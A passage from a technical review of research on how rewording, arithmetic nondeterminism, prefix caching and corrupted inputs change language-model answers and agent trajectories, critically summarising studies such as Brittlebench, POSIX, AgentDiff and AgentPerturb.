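The MMLU results are strong but somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose the range of layers (52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen, 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma) using the same MMLU data. On ReClor, the margin alone did better than the full score for Qwen, and the full score predicted an average failure rate of 10% when the true rate was 2.5%. The ranking is also uncertain because there were only 15 failures. A variant that replaces the gain with the length of the difference at the end of the range reached 0.978, but for Qwen the researchers devised it after seeing the first result.

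Some of the rewrites may have changed the task. In an AI-assisted audit of 600 pairs, three of the six families failed a strict check that the task had stayed the same. Removing the rejected pairs barely changed the AUROC (0.953, compared with 0.957 for all the audited pairs), so the score doesn't seem to depend on them.

The displacement and the gain help distinguish rewrites that fail from rewrites of the same question that succeed, which the margin can't do because it is the same for every rewrite of a question. Among rewrites of the same question, a simple sum of the displacement and the gain ranked a failure above a success 81% of the time.

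The direction of a hidden difference matters as well as its size, as the flip condition above suggests. Hu and colleagues took 72 failures in Qwen and moved the hidden vector at layer 54 halfway back towards its value for the original question. This restored the right answer in 51% of cases, while random changes of the same length restored it in 3%. The harmful direction also depends on the layout of the question. In a later experiment with four orderings of the answer options, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused an error in only one ordering, and none did so in all four.

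Calculating the score requires the correct answer and the hidden vectors for both versions of the question, so it cannot serve as a warning to a user who has typed a single prompt. Testers can use it to find weak points. In a search over 241 new questions, 20% of the rewrites selected as risky by their score caused errors, compared with 2.5% of those rated safe.

### Divergence over many tokens

Jaca and colleagues followed the difference through a whole answer. They added a random vector, usually of length 0.00035 or 0.0004, to the embeddings of the prompt. A much smaller vector would have disappeared in 16-bit rounding, and a much larger one could have changed the first token. Most pairs of runs separated abruptly. The finite-time exponent was often negative until the first different token, where it turned positive, and the distance between the runs soon levelled off.

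The exponent for such a jump depends almost entirely on when the jump happens. If the distance stays near 0.001 and leaps to 1 at token 50, the average growth rate is ln(1,000)/50 ≈ 0.14 per token. If it leaps at token 200, the rate is 0.03. Neither rate describes the growth at any particular token, which is a good reason to report the waiting time instead, as Jaca and colleagues recommend.

Jaca and colleagues' choice of distance affected how sudden the separation looked. They compared hidden vectors by the angle between them, and whole stretches of text by four other measures. These included dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences that move at different speeds, and the Hausdorff distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two sets of points. When they replaced the hidden vectors with one embedding per generated sentence, the curves rose more smoothly. This is weak evidence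 of gradual growth, because an embedding that summarises a whole sentence will smooth out any sudden step.

Changing the size of the initial perturbation would be a better test. If differences grow exponentially at rate λ, making the perturbation ten times smaller should delay the first flip by a fixed ln(10)/λ tokens. If the difference instead stays about the same size until the model reaches a near-tie, a perturbation ten times smaller can flip a token only when the tie is about ten times closer, so the wait should be roughly ten times longer.

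The same study computed exact Jacobians for the parts of each layer. For the feed-forward network, it reports the largest stretch and the average squared stretch of a randomly chosen direction:

λ̄ = ‖J‖² / D

where ‖J‖² is again the sum of the squared entries and D is the length of the hidden vector (1,536 numbers). The largest stretch exceeded 1 in every layer and λ̄ exceeded 1 in all but the first few. Both were highest near the end of the stack. The largest stretch of attention over the whole sequence also exceeded 1 in every layer, and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Part of that growth may come from adding up changes across tokens. If a change to one early token shifts N later tokens by the same amount c, the combined change is c√N even though no token has moved by more than c.

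Jaca and colleagues compare these expansions, and the shrinking by normalisation, to the stretching and folding that keep a chaotic system bounded. But a Jacobian of one part of one layer cannot give a growth rate over tokens, because it leaves out the other parts and the choice of token. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the layer analysis on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, but they followed whole answers only in the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

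The paper's abstract says that language models show "hallmark signatures of chaos". Its other evidence is plots showing when a run returns close to an earlier state, and estimates of how many dimensions the run occupies. In the last layer, both resemble those of standard chaotic systems. But numbered lists and repeated templates in the text produced some of the striking patterns in the plots, and the estimated dimension varied with the distance measure used. The experiments establish sensitivity to tiny changes but not exponential growth from token to token, and the paper says that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent.

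Farid's survey is consistent with this reading. It lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues, but treats the exponent over tokens, a rate that would predict when two runs will separate, as an open problem.

### Why identical prompts diverge at temperature zero

The perturbation can come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic instead of from the prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows how the order of operations can change a result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

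When the same prompt produces different numerical results on a server, the usual cause is batching. The server's routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention can split up their sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling at once, which the user can't control. Many people blame graphics chips for finishing their parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

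Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, reduced this to one. These routines are slower, and a forum thread about the paper gives 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built the same method into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

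Yuan and colleagues measured how much number format matters. They ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy in BF16 was 9 percentage points, or almost three problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens.

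Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, varied by only 1.7 points in accuracy and 211 tokens in answer length on the same problems. Long answers offer more chances for a flip, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens were often nearly tied in the reasoning models. But the comparison exaggerates the difference in length, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32 kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

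*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding can also affect results when the temperature is above zero, because it shifts the probabilities themselves.

Caching can cause divergence even when a server handles one request at a time. An agent sends its whole growing transcript at every step, so servers save work by storing the intermediate results for the part they have already processed (prefix caching). A server can add numbers in a different order when it reads stored results than when it recomputes them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that turning on prefix caching changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families.

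*Same Request, Different Answer* isolates this effect by fixing the batch size at one. Without reuse of the cache, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. With reuse, many of the tool-using tasks took a different course. The share depended strongly on quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. Averaged over ten orders of the tasks, Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

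| Weight format | Tasks that diverged | Median change in logit margin | Tokens with a margin below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 | 0.6% |

The last two columns come from a single order of the tasks. Near-ties were about equally common in all four formats, so quantisation caused more flips mainly because it made the cache change the margin by more. Most of this increase came from the routines that calculate with quantised weights. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file and used the ordinary routines, divergence fell to 33%. They tested this amplification in only one serving program, llama.cpp, so it may differ in others.

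The divergence was repeatable. When the researchers restored the cache to a known state, each method reproduced its own output exactly, but the two outputs still differed. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer unless the cache also starts in the same state.

In a single-step mathematics test, the cache changed the output for only 3.5% of problems with 16-bit weights. If each of the roughly ten requests in a tool-using task independently had the same chance of changing, about 30% of tasks would diverge, close to the 37% observed. The tasks are different, so the agreement may be partly luck. Across the whole mathematics test, including the quantised versions, the cache changed whether an answer was correct in 20 of 1,300 cases. The cached run was correct in 13 of those cases and the recomputed run in the other seven, so the cache had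 no clear effect on accuracy.

Caching can also distort a study of rewording. If the server has already processed the original prompt, it can reuse the stored results, but it must recompute a reworded version from the first changed token onwards. The two runs then differ in their arithmetic as well as their wording. Researchers can avoid this by turning prefix caching off or clearing the cache before every run.

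## How far a reworded prompt changes a single answer

Once researchers have numerical noise under control, they can measure the effect of wording by giving a model several versions of one question and comparing its answers. Published estimates range from almost no effect to a 76-percentage-point swing in accuracy. The studies used models of different ages, but they also changed the prompts by very different amounts and scored the answers in different ways.

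### Kinds of rewording, and checks on meaning

Most studies use some of these changes, shown here on an invented question.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Can I return shoes that I bought in May? |
| Typos | Can I retrun shoes that I bougth in May? |
| Synonym | Can I return shoes that I purchased in May? |
| Paraphrase | I bought shoes in May. Is it possible to send them back? |
| Reordering | Shoes that I bought in May, can I return them? |
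| Formatting | QUESTION - Can I return shoes that I bought in May? |
| Irrelevant text | It is sunny today. Can I return shoes that I bought in May? |

The safest way to change a prompt without changing its meaning is to keep the wording the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar in which each field of a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. Their program varies the capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering of options, but never the wording.

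Typos and paraphrases can change what a question asks, so they need to be checked. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions, covering the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. It rejected five. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. The failures involved changes to critical words, such as a split in "greater than".

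A question can pass this check and still become much harder to read. By default, the Brittlebench program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most hurried users would make. The resulting loss of accuracy partly measures how well a model reads damaged text, rather than how sensitive it is to a change that a reader would barely notice.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the spread:

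spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, over all formats tested

Sclar and colleagues tried ten random prompt formats on each of 53 tasks, mainly with Llama 2 and Falcon models. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

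The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it tends to rise as researchers test more formats. Part of it also comes from chance. If ten formats were equally good, with an accuracy of about 50%, and each was tested on its own random set of 1,000 questions, the spread would still average 4.9 points. Testing every format on the same questions reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

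Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use probabilities instead of accuracy. For N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, with answers y₁ to y_N, their index is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

where Lⱼ is the length of answer yⱼ in tokens. The formula takes each answer and measures how much its probability changes when another version replaces the prompt that produced it. It can therefore detect a change in confidence even when the answer stays the same, and it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

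The tests covered eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, the sensitivity index was 1.12 for changes of template, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for typos. If the index uses natural logarithms, these values mean that the probability per token typically changed by factors of 3.1, 1.17 and 1.09. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the template value from 1.12 to 0.51 for Llama 2 7B, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive.

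The index ψ takes a lot of computation, since 21 versions of a question require 420 comparisons. It can also be large when answers differ only in phrasing, for example when one prompt makes "Yes" more likely and another makes "Certainly" more likely.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two scores for classification tasks. Let p(c | x) be the average probability, over all versions of the instruction, that the model puts input x in class c. With C classes, the sensitivity is

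S(x) = −Σ p(c | x) · ln p(c | x) / ln C

It is 0 if every version leads to the same class and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all classes. Consistency compares two inputs x and x′ that belong in the same class:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ | p(c | x) − p(c | x′) |

Suppose a model sorts customer messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other", using three versions of the instruction. All four messages below are about refunds.

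| Message | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refund | refund | delivery | 0.58 |
| B | delivery | refund | refund | 0.58 |
| C | refund | delivery | refund | 0.58 |
| D | delivery | delivery | delivery | 0 |

The sensitivity for message A is −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) / ln 3 = 0.58, and the mean across all four messages is 0.43. The wording changed the answer for three messages, but the spread in accuracy is zero because each version gets two of the four right. Message D has a sensitivity of zero because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Consistency is 1 between any two of the first three messages, and 0.33 between any of them and D.

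Errica and colleagues used 30 versions of each instruction. Llama 3 70B was most sensitive on ten questions about dates, such as "When is the summer solstice?", which it had to assign to the class "Number". After they added a sentence saying that dates belong to that class, correct classifications of these questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Much of the sensitivity on these questions had come from an unclear instruction, which the prompt writer could fix.

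### Wording against difficulty

A model may fail a question because the question is hard or because of how someone worded it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Their brittleness score is the second term as a share of the total. In the example above, the total is 0.25, with 0.083 between messages and 0.167 within them, so the brittleness is 67%.

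The study covered eight models and six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The table gives results for six of the models, tested without solved examples in the prompt. Each loss is in percentage points and comes from the most harmful change in its group.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos, spacing and other word damage | Padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | Paraphrase |
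|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing the worst change in each group overstates the typical loss. Claude lost 6.5 points with runs of extra spaces and 4.3 with typos, but only 0.2 with spaces around punctuation. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. This result may slightly understate the harm, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier.

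Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. It contributed over half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty mattered most on the other four tests. Accuracy can still fall only modestly, because some rewordings turn wrong answers into right ones and partly offset those that do the reverse, as in the example with the four messages.

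The shares are upper limits, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, because they ran each version only once and couldn't subtract a rerun baseline.

Changes can also compound. Applying two changes in succession lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the loss depended on their order. Letting Claude reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly less sensitive. Its average accuracy loss under three ways of corrupting words fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

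### Why the same meaning can give different probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation based on the model's hidden vectors. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden vectors for two versions of a prompt and y is the correct next token, then for small differences

| ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀) | ≤ ‖∇ ln P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

approximately. The first factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how steeply the log probability changes with h. The second is the distance between the two vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and the product rose. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart. By contrast, they found that ResNet-101, an image classifier, pulled pictures of the same class together through most of its layers.

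This comparison is weaker than it looks because the vectors were not all scaled the same way. ResNet's were rescaled to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 can only come from vectors without that rescaling. Those distances can grow simply because residual stream vectors get longer with depth. Also, a high upper limit on the change in probability allows a large change but does not mean one occurs.

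Liu and Chu also forced the two hidden vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, which reduced the sensitivity. This confirms that the difference between the vectors matters, but removing it would reduce the sensitivity under almost any explanation. Their 11 models had at most 4 billion parameters, and they studied only the next token. Hu and colleagues, as described earlier, found that a linear estimate predicted failures in the larger Qwen3-32B worse than the logit margin alone did.

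In Liu and Chu's experiments, reordering words moved the hidden vectors more than substituting synonyms did, and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, typos moved them more than paraphrases did. Chatterjee and colleagues found the opposite on Alpaca, with paraphrases scoring higher than typos on their index in six of eight models. Liu and Chu's paraphrases replaced only one to three words, while Chatterjee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the whole question. A ranking of edit types means little unless the edits change the prompt by similar amounts.

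Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, links local sensitivity to robustness in general. The thesis defines robustness as

R = 1 − average over prompts x of [ largest D(x, x′) / ln 2 ]

Here x′ is any version within ε edits of x. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Its maximum is ln 2. If D(x, x′) never exceeds L times the number of edits, it follows directly that

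R ≥ 1 − Lε / ln 2

L resembles a condition number, but it has to hold for every prompt and for whole edits, which makes the requirement strict. Guaranteeing R ≥ 0.9 for up to two edits requires L ≤ 0.035, so a single edit may cause no more than 5% of the largest possible divergence.

A small test with GPT-4o-mini gave a result far from this. Maloyan made five harmless edits to each of 20 prompts, such as adding a word or changing the punctuation. The estimate of R was 0.115, and only 5% of the edits left the output exactly the same. But the test compared separately generated answers position by position. One extra word early in an answer misaligns everything after it, so D soon approaches saturation even if both answers say the same thing. Maloyan also ran each original and edited prompt only once, for 120 calls in total, so there is no baseline for how much answers differ when the same prompt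 is rerun.

### How much comes from rigid scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. A scoring program may reject a correct answer because its wording or layout is unexpected. On multiple-choice tests, many studies score the option with the highest probability rather than the answer the model writes.

They gave seven models 12 templates on six tests and scored most of the results twice, once with the usual rigid method and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging whether the answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is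 impossible for 12 values with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

The next table shows how well the model rankings agreed across templates (1 is perfect agreement). In the last column, human graders assessed, for each test, one model's answers to 50 questions.

| Test | Ranking agreement, rigid scoring | Ranking agreement, model as judge | Questions always right or always wrong under all 12 templates |
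|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the rigid method used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and it did as well as the judge. This supports the argument that poor answer matching caused much of the instability elsewhere.

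Almost half of the GPQA questions switched between right and wrong across templates, as did 27% of questions over all six tests. The GPQA result makes it hard to agree with Hua and colleagues, who take the last column as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. Average accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual answers change, which matters to a user who asks only one question. Some of the switches may come from random variation between runs, since each template produced only one answer per question.

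The objection applies most strongly to the 2023 results. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by the probabilities of the options, so their 76-point spread is a poor guide to what a user would see. The objection also applies to part of Brittlebench, whose scoring program reads only an option letter inside a required tag. When the prompts included solved examples, padding with quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%. Guessing would give around 25% on questions with four options, so the program probably couldn't read many of the answers.

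Other findings are better supported. Paraphrases had little effect on most Brittlebench models, which agrees with the results of Hua and colleagues, who changed only templates and didn't test typos or damaged words. Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points, and this drop is less likely to be a formatting problem because a strong model should usually be able to put a letter inside a tag. The improvement on questions about dates is also better supported, since a clearer definition of the class fixed the errors.

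### From one answer to many steps

Tolerant scoring works when a person reads the answer, but an agent often passes its output to a program that is as rigid as the scoring methods Hua and colleagues criticise. Romanou and colleagues saw this problem on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. When they split words in the prompt, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", so the code didn't run even though its logic was right.

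A single-answer score also can't show whether a difference will grow. Suppose rewording changes an agent's choice at 5% of steps, independently at each step. Over 20 steps, 64% of runs will contain at least one changed choice. With the same 5% score per step, most of these runs will still end in the same place if the agent usually returns to its original plan at the next step, but most will end somewhere else if each changed choice leads to new information and a new plan.

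A judge can count two correct answers as the same even when their wording differs, but the different wording changes the context for an agent's next step. That difference may disappear, or it may lead to a different tool call. Researchers have to compare whole trajectories to find out which happens.

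## How a changed input spreads through an agent's steps

A reworded request can change an agent's first thought, which can change its tool call, the observation that comes back, and every step that builds on that observation. The request also stays in the context, so it can affect every later step directly.

The difference between two runs can disappear at several points. Two differently worded thoughts may lead to the same tool call. Two different calls may return the same record, for example if one run looks up an order by number and the other by customer name. The agent may correct a failed call after reading the error message, or the two runs may reach the same answer by different steps. But if an agent departs from its plan, the observations it collects stay in its context and can still influence it after it returns to the plan.

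### Two short traces, compared by hand

Suppose a shop's agent is asked "Can I return shoes that I bought in May?" in one run and "I bought shoes in May. Is it possible to send them back?" in another. The table shows each action and, after the arrow, its result.

| Step | Original run | Reworded run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order → shoes, 20 May | Look up the order → shoes, 20 May | Same |
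| 2 | Open the returns policy → 60 days | Open the exchanges policy → 30 days | First divergence |
| 3 | Count days since purchase → 41 | Check stock → size available | No match |
| 4 | Answer: yes | Count days since purchase → 41 | Matches original step 3 |
| 5 | – | Answer: no | Different answer |

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, define cascade depth as the number of consecutive steps after the first divergence that match no later step of the original run. This can be read as including or excluding the diverging step itself, so the depth here is 2 or 1. The count stops at step 4, where the agent returns to its original path. But a shallow cascade can do as much harm as a deep one. The agent still gives the wrong answer because it compares the 41 days with the 30-day limit it read while off that path.

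The depth also depends on what counts as a match. A strict match requires identical text apart from spacing, so if the agent had written "work out the days" instead of "count the days", the cascade would have continued to the end of the run. A looser match requires only that steps share enough of their distinctive words. Comparing steps by number makes the two runs differ at step 4, even though the reworded run is only doing the original calculation one step late.

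### Rewording compared with reformatting

Zhang and Guo tested whether agents react more to changes in the words that carry a question's content than to changes in its presentation. They used paraphrases and synonyms as "meaning-bearing" changes, and reordering, formatting and an added irrelevant sentence as presentation changes. None of the five is supposed to change the correct answer.

The experiments covered ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on three benchmarks: GSM8K (arithmetic problems), MATH (competition problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents). Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's steps. ReAct alternates thoughts, actions and observations. Chain-of-thought has the model write out its reasoning without acting, so many of these "agents" used no tools. There were 60 combinations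 of model, benchmark and scaffold, and a comparison of different paraphrase writers added eight more.

For each combination c and type of change o, the inconsistency rate is the share of the N questions whose final answer differs from the agent's own answer to the original:

IR(c, o) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ answer to variant i ≠ answer to original i ]

Δ(c) = mean IR of the two meaning-bearing changes − mean IR of the three presentation changes

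If paraphrases change 30% of answers and synonyms change 20%, the average is 25%. If the three presentation changes alter 15%, 10% and 5%, their average is 10%, so Δ is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. A change from a wrong answer to a right one also counts as inconsistent.

A paraphrase usually alters more of the text than a new layout does, so Zhang and Guo matched the two kinds of change by edit distance, roughly the share of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Within each combination, they sorted the variants into ten bins by distance and kept equal numbers of paraphrases and layout changes from each bin. The average gap rose slightly, from 18.90 to 19.69 points, and was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. Matching by shared words, sentence embeddings or change in length gave similar gaps, from 18.9 to 20.9 points.

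However, two changes with the same edit distance can disturb a question by different amounts. Paraphrases had an average edit distance of 0.480 and irrelevant sentences 0.485, but adding a sentence leaves every word of the question in place. At high severity, the comparison is therefore largely between a question reworded throughout and an intact question with an extra sentence.

### How much of the gap is real

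Qwen2.5-3B wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether they still had the same answer. Models this small could easily have dropped a condition and failed to detect the change. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes, and a program checked that they kept all the numbers, so these were much less likely to alter the task. If one in ten of the meaning-bearing variants had a new correct answer and the agents gave it, that alone would add about ten points to the gap. Zhang and Guo report no human check of equivalence.

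Without the Qwen models, the average gap falls to 11.10 points across the remaining 48 combinations. The 20 Qwen combinations must average about 40 points, so they account for much of the overall gap.

The gap was much smaller in a new test with Qwen2.5-14B, which used 200 questions per combination instead of 20 to 50. Zhang and Guo had predicted a positive gap for capable models on the more tractable benchmarks. The gap was positive in three of four such combinations, but the average across the four was only 1.08 points. The paper emphasises an average of 10.0 points, which pools these four combinations with 12 earlier ones that averaged 13.0.

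Two other results are hard to reconcile with the main finding. The table for this test includes 28 combinations from the original set, and only 14 of them have a positive gap. If all 28 belong to the 68, at most 54 of the 68 could be positive. When a different model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, rejudged a sample of 1,486 decisions, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations, barely more than the 18 expected by chance.

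The paper also has no rerun baseline and doesn't state the temperature. Ordinary variation between runs should affect both groups of changes about equally, so most of it cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. But the inconsistency rates themselves still include that variation, so they can't show how often rewording alone changes an answer.

Rewording may well affect agents more than reformatting does, but the evidence for a gap near 20 points is weak. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by GPT-4o did little harm to most models, which is another reason to doubt the quality of the paraphrases behind that gap.

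### Where the traces separate

The Qwen2.5-14B test also recorded the steps of 1,800 runs. Rewording and presentation changes had similar effects at the first step. After that, rewording moved the agent's thoughts further from the original run than presentation changes did. The difference was 5.6 points of similarity at step 2, 9.3 at step 3 and 8.8 at step 4. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence" because someone who watched only the first action would miss it.

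The difference in cascade depth was 0.17 steps, or about one extra step in every six runs. It varied across tasks. In the original set of models, it was 0.38 steps on GSM8K, 0.04 on MATH and −0.17 on HotpotQA, and only the GSM8K result was clearly different from zero. These averages include only runs whose final answer changed, so they don't measure how quickly successful runs recovered.

The drop in similarity also has more than one possible explanation. Thoughts that repeat the new wording of a question will look less like the original thoughts even if the reasoning is the same. Zhang and Guo compare thoughts by step number, so one extra step can lower the similarity of all the steps after it. Runs can also diverge when the input is unchanged. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs on the same prompt first differ within the first 1% of the trajectory.

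### Errors in instructions, memory and tools

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. Each test changed one of four parts of the agent's input: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the tools. The change removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, which gives 12 types of change. The correct result stays the same, but the agent may need to take different steps to reach it, such as asking the user for missing information. Only the irrelevant additions are perturbations in the strict sense.

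The tasks came from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon requires work across several software applications and is scored pass or fail. Each model attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, with each task run once unchanged and once with each of the 12 changes.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → changed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → changed | Relative loss |
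|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
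| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Each episode ran only once, at the provider's default temperature, so this study has no rerun baseline either. But random variation should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, and all 20 comparisons show a loss. The overall effect is therefore very likely real, while the figures for single models are rough. A clean Toolathlon score of 16 means four solved tasks, and one more success would have made it 20. (The score of 34.0 for GPT-5.6-Sol can't come from 25 single pass-or-fail runs, which only produce multiples of four.)

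Xu and colleagues conclude that where a change is made matters more than what kind of change it is. They correlated how much damage different types of change did across 75 model-task pairs. The average correlation was 0.45 for two types that affected the same place, 0.37 for two of the same kind, and 0.39 for two that shared neither place nor kind. This supports their conclusion only weakly, because the 95% interval for the difference between 0.45 and 0.37 runs from 0.00 to 0.15. The most harmful changes were to the written procedures on APEX-Agents and to the user's request on Toolathlon. On Toolathlon, removing information from the request did far more damage than any other change.

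The researchers read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after solving the clean version, to see how the errors spread. The agent never suspected that its input had been altered, and in 27 runs it never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13 runs it accepted a corrupted value and used it in later reasoning. Because all of these runs failed, they can't show how often agents notice a problem and recover.

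In one task, an agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars, where 17.1 and 4.5 are the buyer's and the target's prices as multiples of earnings and 466 is the target's earnings. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but left it in two places in a slide deck that the agent could read. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, and reported that as the answer.

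Recovery can also take many more tokens. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a change, it used 73% more tokens on average than in clean successes, but the median hardly moved because a few very long runs caused the increase. False tool descriptions were especially harmful, reducing success by 21 percentage points and adding about 98,000 tokens to the average success, whereas removing a tool reduced success by 5 points. Each figure is based on 19 cases, so the difference in success is three tasks. Still, it makes sense that a missing tool does less harm, since the agent can see that it is missing.

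### Recovery from one bad step

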